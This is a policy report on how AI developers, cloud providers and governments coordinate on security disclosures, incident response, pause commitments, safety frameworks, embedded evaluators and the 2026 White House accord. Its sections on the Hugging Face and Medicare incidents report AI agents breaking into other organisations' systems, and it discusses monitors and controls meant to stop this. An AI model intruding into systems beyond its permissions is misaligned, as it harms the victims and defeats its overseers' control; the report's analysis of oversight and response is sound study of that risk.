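About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gives some fair reasons, including that many reports were recent and that it may have missed some repairs. It also admits that it was adding to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. More partners would find more flaws, but these volunteers would have no more time to repair them.

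Secrecy was another early problem because Anthropic's first agreements with its partners restricted what they could tell others. In May, Anthropic allowed them to publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Sharing findings can save two companies that use the same faulty program from investigating it separately.

At the end of April, press reports said that the White House opposed the first plan for expansion, which would have added about 70 organisations for a total of roughly 120. Officials were concerned about security and believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. If they were right about computing power, adding users could have slowed service for existing ones, including the National Security Agency.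 Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, more than twice the number that officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others, but doesn't explain how the disagreement ended. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

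Anthropic could apply those requirements because it was checking organisations. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended instead on each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not check in real time. A controlled release therefore works best if the government and the developer agree beforehand on which facts about users the developer must be able to check.

### Do a few providers make coordination easier?

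Information is easier to collect when there are only a few cloud providers. A regulator could agree on one format for usage records with a handful of companies, whose combined records would cover many of the largest training runs.

It is also more likely that every provider will refuse a customer when there are few providers. Suppose a reckless developer needs only one willing provider, and each provider independently has an 80% chance of turning it down. The chance that all of them refuse is 51% with three providers and 11% with ten. Providers can't safely raise these odds by agreeing to refuse together, because US courts sometimes treat a joint boycott as illegal per se. A law that specified when providers must refuse would remove this legal risk, and no provider would lose the customer to a less careful rival in the same country.

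The customer could still go abroad. US officials have alleged that Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit. Heim and colleagues expect strict rules in one country to push risky projects towards countries with weaker ones. They suggest an international body modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, with access to advanced chips as the reward for taking part. They acknowledge that governments have less of a common interest in regulating AI than in stopping money laundering, since some may want to attract AI companies with lax rules.

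Providers could probably help most when developers want to delay but do not trust one another to do it. If developers A and B each promised to stop training for two months, a regulator could ask their providers whether the large runs had ended, then tell both developers the answer without revealing their release plans. This would not work well for Google, which would be reporting on itself. It would also be less useful if the developers had promised to hold back a finished model, because a provider could see a sudden rise in public traffic but not which model was answering.

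## How urgent joint decisions are made

Developers that want to pause training for two months have time to arrange checks with their cloud providers, but they have much less time when attackers may already be using a flaw or a model has broken into somebody's computers. The work then has eight steps, which the Frontier Model Forum collectively calls incident response, as opposed to routine sharing or formal reporting.

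| Step | Task | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice the flaw or intrusion and confirm that it is real | Checking takes experts, and there are few of them |
| Attribution | Find out whose product or agent is responsible | The victim has half of the evidence and the developer has the other half |
| Notification | Warn those affected | Lawyers must clear the message, and nobody knows whom to call |
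| Choosing a lead | Decide who coordinates and who speaks | Several bodies have a claim and none can overrule the others |
| Limiting who knows | Choose who hears before the public | Every addition makes a leak more likely and every omission leaves someone unprepared |
| Preparing a fix | Write, test and install a repair | One company's repair depends on another's |
| Public disclosure | Tell everyone else | The group waits for its slowest member |
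| Review | Find out what went wrong | Staff have moved on, and lawyers dislike written admissions |

The steps can overlap. A developer can warn a victim before anyone knows who caused an intrusion, and engineers can start a repair before the parties have agreed on a lead.

AI models can now produce claims faster than people can check them, which makes detection harder to finish. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find better attacks on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it was correct. A company in that position can warn others after one week and risk a false alarm,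 or wait about five weeks until the checking is done. It would usually do better to send an early notice that states how much checking remains.

HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the day after Anthropic's report. They could act that quickly because HAWK was still experimental. Replacing encryption that banks and governments already use takes years.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

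In October OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some leading cryptographers were worried about where such progress would lead. On 16 November Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers draft papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems thought to be too hard even for quantum computers to solve. The US government also received drafts before publication.

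The recipients kept the contents secret for two weeks, but not the fact that something was coming. On 27 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that he had "specific information" about a major theoretical result that the labs would soon release. He said it would not put systems in use in imminent danger, but that he had heard rumours of other results that would (Freedom Bunker, *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy*, 2026). Two days later Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on disclosing broken encryption methods and notifying those affected. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views (The Block, *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks*,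 2026), and Weis was explaining that the group was independent and that he had not announced anything.

Anthropic published four papers on the night of 30 November. The main result was a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards that the US government wants organisations to adopt. The algorithm is faster than earlier ones on large enough problems, but far slower at the sizes used in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group calculated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The group expected the attack to improve and recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they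 can support.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). His complaint is reasonable, because once the rumours had started, Anthropic could probably have said in one sentence, without revealing the method, that the coming papers threatened no system in use.

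A more serious warning followed on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) announced that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not name the affected methods. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) adds that the administration was bringing together AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers to strengthen digital systems before criminals and hostile states had the same capabilities.

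The NSA also issued separate guidance for the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told these networks' operators and suppliers to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, and to find and remove several methods not approved for government use. Some of those methods protect websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies, but the NSA did not claim that anyone had broken the methods. For systems that can't be upgraded yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. An executive order from June already required high-value government systems to use post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031.

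Late the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle released a joint statement (text in NDTV Profit, 2026). They said they "strongly support" the government's guidance, urged organisations to move to the post-quantum standards as soon as possible, and said they were helping others do so. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details.

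Eight companies can rarely approve a text within hours, so they had probably prepared it with the agencies beforehand. The text was also easy to sign because it supported existing standards and set no deadline for the signatories. Cloudflare went further on its own and brought its target for post-quantum encryption forward to 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*.

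| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shares its lattice drafts | Cryptography Incident Review Group |
| "Recent weeks" before 3 December | The NSA asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research | Press reports citing unnamed people |
| 27–29 November | Rumours spread online | Public posts |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes, and the group assesses the result | Both organisations |
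| "Recently", before 2 December | AI companies disclose other discoveries to the US government | US and British officials |
| 2 December | The three agencies and eight companies issue their statements | Published texts |
| 3 December | Britain says the discovery is separate from Anthropic's papers | British official, on the record |

### Confirmed and unconfirmed

The US agencies did not say whether their warning concerned Anthropic's papers, and many readers assumed that it did. That was unlikely, because the NSA's advice referred to several companies and still recommended the lattice standards, even though Anthropic's papers had slightly lowered confidence in them.

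Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, went much further on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him saying that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned other algorithms in current use, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as the papers. His statement is the best public evidence that the discovery and the papers are separate. It isn't fully independent, because Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. It also doesn't rule out that Anthropic was among the companies that made the second discovery. Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had found it and why the details were secret.

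Lausson (2026), in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*, relays a New York Times report of 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, with further work continuing only in a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. The Financial Times also reported the request and said that it did not concern Anthropic's lattice papers. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. He may have been responding to the NSA, but the New York Times also reported that OpenAI had closed off this research before the request.

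If the reports are right, the government asked two rivals to stop the same work, and each could comply without an agreement with the other. Nobody has reported whether both complied. A request to these two alone would also leave out Google and every foreign developer.

The case also shows how an agency can take the lead without anyone announcing it. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said US cyber policy had had "no single coordinating authority". Thirteen months later three agencies signed the warning, but the NSA seems to have led, since it wrote the detailed guidance and the British sent it questions. An intelligence agency can handle secrets well but is a less natural choice for explaining a risk to hospitals and small businesses.

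Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms. Organisations could follow that advice without knowing what the flaw was, which is the best argument for keeping it secret. But a bank with hundreds of systems also needs to know which to upgrade first. The agencies could have published an order of priority without explaining how any attack worked.

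Somebody else may also find the weakness before the repair is finished. If the chance of that is 5% each month, the chance that nobody finds it in four years, roughly the time until the end of 2030, is less than 9%. The 5% is invented, but the real figure may well be rising as more developers train models that are good at mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants the labs to work with outside cryptographers and share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. The case for sharing failed attacks is strong, but the NSA has a fair reason to want some delay before the labs share an attack that worked against a system in use.

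### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known long embargo in computing concerned Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that could let one program read another's private data. The flaws were in hardware, so the case is only an analogy for AI, but it also involved competing manufacturers, cloud providers and governments.

Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's security research team, reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, according to his post *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel* (2018). Project Zero normally allows 90 days before publication, so the deadline would have been 30 August. It extended the deadline, eventually to 9 January 2018, because operating systems and cloud services needed changes as well as the chips.

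More companies therefore had to know. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and several Linux companies worked on repairs, and meanwhile academic researchers found the flaws independently. Linux is open-source, so its developers publish changes as they make them, and outsiders noticed unusually urgent changes to how it protected memory. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained in a public note why AMD's chips didn't need one of these changes, which gave readers a strong hint about the flaws. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days early, after an embargo of 216 days.

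Leaks become more likely towards the end of an embargo, as more organisations are told. Suppose each organisation that knows has a 1% chance of leaking each month. If three know for the first two months, ten for the next three and 40 for the last two, there is a 69% chance of a leak, and the last two months account for about two-thirds of the exposure, measured in organisation-months. If all 40 know from the start, the chance is 94%. Telling organisations in stages therefore reduces the risk of a leak, but those told last have the least time to prepare.

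Some organizations had no time to prepare before flaws in Intel's chips became public. McMillan and Lin (2018), in the Wall Street Journal's *Intel Warned Chinese Companies of Chip Flaws Before U.S. Government*, reported that Intel had told large customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws before it told American officials. Joyent, a smaller American cloud provider, had to start its response when the news became public, while its biggest competitors had been working for months. Nellis (2018), in Reuters' *Intel did not tell U.S. cyber officials about chip flaws until made public*, reported that Intel later told Congress it had not informed the government's cyber emergency team because it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

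That reason is weak, because a government has its own computers to protect and also advises others on protecting theirs. The CERT Coordination Center, a US-funded body at Carnegie Mellon University that normally helps manage such disclosures, at first advised people to replace their processors, but soon changed this to installing updates. Officials and coordinators with even a week's notice could have prepared better advice.

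Intel also limited contact among the people writing repairs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains stable versions of Linux, complained in August 2018 that the company had kept Linux suppliers from working together until the last week of December 2017. Even after seven months of secrecy, one of Intel's updates made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January 2018 the company told customers to stop installing it.

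In 2026 the order of notification was almost the reverse of 2017. The US government learned of the discovery before the public did, shared it with Britain and helped assess it. The published statements do not show whether smaller cloud providers were briefed as Cloudflare was. The 2017 embargo also gave engineers time to create a repair. In December 2026 the recommended replacements already existed, but installing them was slow, and no embargo could reasonably last until everyone had finished.

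### Notice after Hugging Face and Medicare

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, its developer may be the last to know. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage give the dates of the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 11 July | 0 |
| Attack ends | 13 July | 2 |
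| Hugging Face discloses it publicly | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | 26 August | 46 |

Hugging Face detected the attack and told the public four days before OpenAI realized that its agents had carried it out. Waiting to find out who was responsible would have been a mistake, because every other company running agents could use the announcement to check its own, and OpenAI could not start to contain its agents until it knew they were involved.

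Legal deadlines often don't account for this first delay because they start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. If the code covered an escape from a test, which is disputed, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, 12 days after the attack ended. A developer with poor monitoring would have had a later deadline because it would have learned of its model's involvement later.

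An incident in June involving OpenAI agents and Australia's Medicare portal raises a different difficulty, because a public health system may hold records about millions of people who would also need to be told of a breach. Australia's Privacy Act gives an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal data up to 30 days to assess it. The organisation must then notify the privacy regulator and the people at risk as soon as practicable. This duty falls on whoever holds the data, usually the victim of an intrusion rather than the agent's developer.

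The two delays can add up. If a developer took nine days to identify its agents, as OpenAI did in July, and only then warned an Australian agency that had noticed nothing, the agency could spend another 30 days on its assessment. Patients might hear nothing for 39 days even though nobody had missed a deadline. Requiring developers to warn the owner of the affected system within a day or so of a well-founded suspicion would shorten the wait, and they wouldn't have to explain the cause first.

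### Filing plans before the emergency

In all these cases, people worked out whom to tell while the problem was under way. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to make them do this earlier. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would keep a library of them. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for the scenarios that concern them, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and which resources they had set aside.

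The plans would be dated and follow a standard format so that the authority could compare them and look for gaps. If Amazon's plan relied on the NSA to warn smaller cloud providers, and the NSA's plan relied on Amazon to do so, the authority could point this out before an incident. The scenarios could be made public and the plans shared only with those who need them. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

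Mengesha draws analogies from other industries. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, so they do not have to negotiate during an epidemic about whether to report. He accepts that AI incidents are harder to classify than outbreaks, and argues that the registry should be judged by whether it improves on present coordination, not whether it guarantees success.

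Planning for scenarios in advance probably would have helped in the encryption case. After the HAWK result in July, a panel could easily have written a scenario in which a model finds a weakness in encryption already in use. The plans would have settled who speaks first, who answers rumours and which companies get a briefing, but they could not have settled whether a particular attack was correct or how much of it to reveal. Mengesha's list of participants would also need additions, since it leaves out the academic cryptographers who checked Anthropic's papers.

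The registry would have helped less with Meltdown and Spectre. Comparing plans would have shown that nobody intended to warn companies like Joyent, but it would not have obliged anyone to do so. Chip makers are also not on Mengesha's list, and Intel had commercial reasons to tell its largest customers first.

In the Hugging Face case, a good plan could have saved about three days. For example, if OpenAI had promised to search its agents' records within 24 hours of another company announcing an intrusion by automated agents, it would have searched them by 17 July instead of 20 July. The attack was already over, but OpenAI could have contained the agents sooner.

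### Would companies file vague plans?

Companies have good reasons to write plans that commit them to very little. Mengesha notes that vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while a fixed trigger limits what managers can decide later. If a trigger is badly chosen, false alarms damage the company's credibility and missed warnings let harm build up. Even a clear plan becomes less useful unless somebody keeps its indicators and contacts up to date.

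He would reward detailed plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Public computing power is unlikely to tempt a company of Anthropic's size, but contracts might. He also suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs.

A bond alone could make the problem worse by rewarding vague plans. Suppose a developer posts $100 million, there is a 20% chance each year that its trigger occurs, and a 25% chance that it would then rather lose the bond than act. A clear plan costs it an expected $5 million a year, while a vague plan costs nothing because nobody can prove that the trigger occurred. Doubling the bond doubles the advantage of being vague, unless the registry rejects vague plans or pays developers more than the expected loss for clear ones.

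The registry could avoid much of this by writing the triggers itself and leaving companies to fill in a form. The entries below are invented.

| Question | Vague answer | Answer that others can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the response? | A significant event | Another company announces an intrusion by AI agents |
| What will you do? | Investigate as appropriate | Search our agents' records and tell that company the result |
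| How soon? | Promptly | Within 24 hours |
| Who decides? | Senior leadership | The duty officer, who may stop any agent without further approval |
| How can others reach you? | Through our website | A telephone line that somebody answers at all hours |

Outsiders can see this trigger, so a company can't delay the deadline by failing to check its own systems. The authority could also easily test part of the plan by calling the number at 3 a.m. A company could still answer every question precisely and promise almost nothing, for example by setting itself a 30-day deadline. Other companies would at least know this before an emergency and could arrange to get their warnings from someone else.

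## What makes joint commitments hold

Filing a plan is a precommitment, a promise about what a developer will do if a certain event happens. The developer may still abandon the plan when the event comes, because following it could mean losing customers to a rival that made no such promise. When several developers make a promise together, each also has to worry that the others will break it first.

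### Four conditions

A joint commitment needs four things to survive competition. It must be clear enough for everyone to agree whether a company has met it. Someone outside the company must be able to check. A company that breaks the commitment must face consequences. And a company that keeps it needs some protection against losing out to companies that don't.

A promise to pause "if the risks become unacceptable" sets no clear duty, since a developer can always say the risks are still acceptable. It is much harder to evade a promise not to release any model that scores above 60% on a named biology test until an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards. But if the developer runs the test alone, it can test a weaker version of the model, so the laboratory also needs to observe the test.

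In the earlier example of a dilemma, a guaranteed fine of 1.5 points for releasing makes delay the better choice for developer A only if B delays too. If B releases, A still gets 0 for delaying and 0.5 for releasing. A government could provide cover by giving a contract worth 1 point to any developer that delayed alone. A would then do better by delaying whatever B did.

Fines are rarely certain, though. If a checker notices half the breaches, and can prove only half of those because the wording is vague, a developer is fined for one breach in four. The fine would then have to be 6 points to deter as much as a certain fine of 1.5 points. Clearer wording or better access for the checker has the same deterrent effect as a larger fine.

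A company can also protect itself by writing an exit clause, which releases it from the promise if a rival does not comply. The clause does not protect the public, because the promise lapses when competition is strongest.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists security testing by company staff and outsiders. The companies also promised to share information about risks and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

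*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which employees can access the model weights. The researchers searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question on which they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

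The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Three of the 30 questions concerned weights, so the 16 companies together earned about eight of the 48 available points. Eleven companies earned none.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so 53% is not the share of promises they kept. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets zero for that commitment, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Its clearest finding is that outsiders could not check whether many of the promises had been kept, because nobody had created a way to monitor them.

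The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. Membership may have encouraged them to do more, but they are also large developers with plenty of safety work to write about.

The duties were unclear too. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than any already released, so a company could catch up with OpenAI's GPT-4 without taking on any duties. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues also point out that some promises hardly suited some of the companies, such as a promise to protect model weights made by a company that mostly doesn't develop models. They suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done about each promise. This would take little effort and make later comparisons much fairer.

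### Safety frameworks with room to manoeuvre

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most developers could improve greatly by copying each other, since one that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

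Commitments are often vaguest where keeping them would require the most sacrifice. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions like pausing development, and leave it unclear who could order or veto a pause. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all become more dangerous together without any of them breaking its framework. Some developers had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

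Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful developer with a short document gets a low score. Their benchmark was an ideal framework from a group led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. A critic could reasonably reject that framework and therefore the scores. The quoted phrases are stronger evidence because readers can see for themselves how much freedom they leave.

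California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. But it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the fine is small for companies of this size. If releasing a model early were worth $500 million, even a guaranteed $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision. The law may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. A regulator can avoid this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's code of practice does to some extent.

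Anthropic, the highest scorer, has since dropped one of its most demanding promises, a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A developer with a long lead can pause for a few months and still be ahead, so Anthropic kept the option to pause for when pausing would set it back least. In the payoffs above, a developer that delays alone gets 0, the worst result, and the old pledge did not protect against that. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, but the result is much the same for a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's restraint.

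### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, try to provide the missing cover by having developers stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work of their own.
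4. The developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

If Google found that a half-trained model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it would stop training that model. It would tell OpenAI and Anthropic about the danger and the test, but not how it had trained the model. Those two companies would stop training models of similar ability, but could keep selling their existing ones. All three would work on safeguards, perhaps filters and ways to remove the knowledge from the model. They would restart training once outside testers could no longer obtain working instructions.

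Under the scheme, Google loses less by being honest about a failed test, because its rivals can't use the pause to overtake it. But false alarms do more harm, because one failed test stops every developer. Suppose six developers each run four tests a year on safe models, and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one unnecessary industry-wide pause is then 38% a year. If the other developers paused only after a second, independent test with the same error rate confirmed the failure, the chance would fall to about 1%. Google would still pause at once after failing a test, and the others would wait a few days for confirmation.

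In a voluntary scheme, a developer that refuses to pause faces only public pressure. A contract between developers could add a penalty but carries antitrust risk. A law requiring tests and pauses would avoid that risk and could meet all four conditions, because it can define the duty, give inspectors access, fine those who break it and bind competitors in the same country, though not those abroad.

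### Amodei's three steps

In 2026, developers took up the idea of slowing down together. After the July statement by senior employees of several labs, Amodei proposed three steps in a September essay: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, which it could arrange without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

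Starting with evaluators makes sense because developers have little reason to slow down if they can't see whether their rivals have. In an assurance problem, reliable reports from inside each company might be most of what developers need, but in a prisoner's dilemma the reports would only help them find out sooner that someone had cheated. Amodei's second step has so far led to talks and a planned standards body, but the developers have published no agreement on the pace of development.

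### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, on 15 October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

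METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Certain details can still be removed, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about how Anthropic builds its models. UA.News writes that Anthropic can request these removals, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require them. METR can tell the public what kind of information it left out and whether it thought the removal was justified, which would make it hard for Anthropic to use these exceptions to hide a serious finding.

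Anthropic compares METR's presence in its offices to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority, because bank inspectors work for a public body that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a later promise, made at the White House, and did not mention Altman's. He may be right that OpenAI is retreating, although the company calls the agreements only a first phase. A company that has made several overlapping promises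 can report on the one it has kept and omit the others, so there is good reason to keep a single list of the promises it has not yet met.

Evaluators inside a company can see things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's models and also on its procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo provides this kind of evaluation and so benefits if others accept the argument, but the dates of the incident support the argument.

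Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly on the results. For example, OpenAI might claim that its monitors check every action its agents take during training. An evaluator could search the records for a training run without monitors, and finding one would disprove the claim. This method also improves the commitment itself, since a developer has to state its claim precisely before anyone can test it. Apollo warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

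Money and fear could both limit what evaluators learn. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay for evaluators' work. An evaluator that depends on one developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. The report also says that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the rules.

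### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four layers of control. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use, and ensure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator will independently assess the controls, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

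The accord covers controls inside each company. None of its four layers limits how fast a company trains models or when it releases them, so a developer could comply fully and still race its rivals. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

The accord has no penalty either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement, that Trump himself called the commitments "morally binding", and that he still opposes federal legislation. Courts may impose some of the missing penalty. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But such lawsuits are about harm, so a company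 that ignored the accord without hurting anyone would have little to fear from them.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates to the duties, which makes them easier to check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
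| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor its models' alignment and keep them from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee review its compliance |

The wording on the board review is weaker than the rest because the companies only "will aim" to hold it by then. The list names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the accord nonbinding. Even so, anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor, though it will be harder to learn whether the auditor is good.

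The accord gives its signatories some protection from being undercut by one another, since all six accepted the same four layers, but none from being undercut by developers outside the group, such as Mistral or Moonshot AI. The Paris call for AI safety and security, an international pledge, has a similar gap. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have signed it. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. If OpenAI shut down a model to keep this promise, Google could go on selling a similar one.

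### A standards authority without a government

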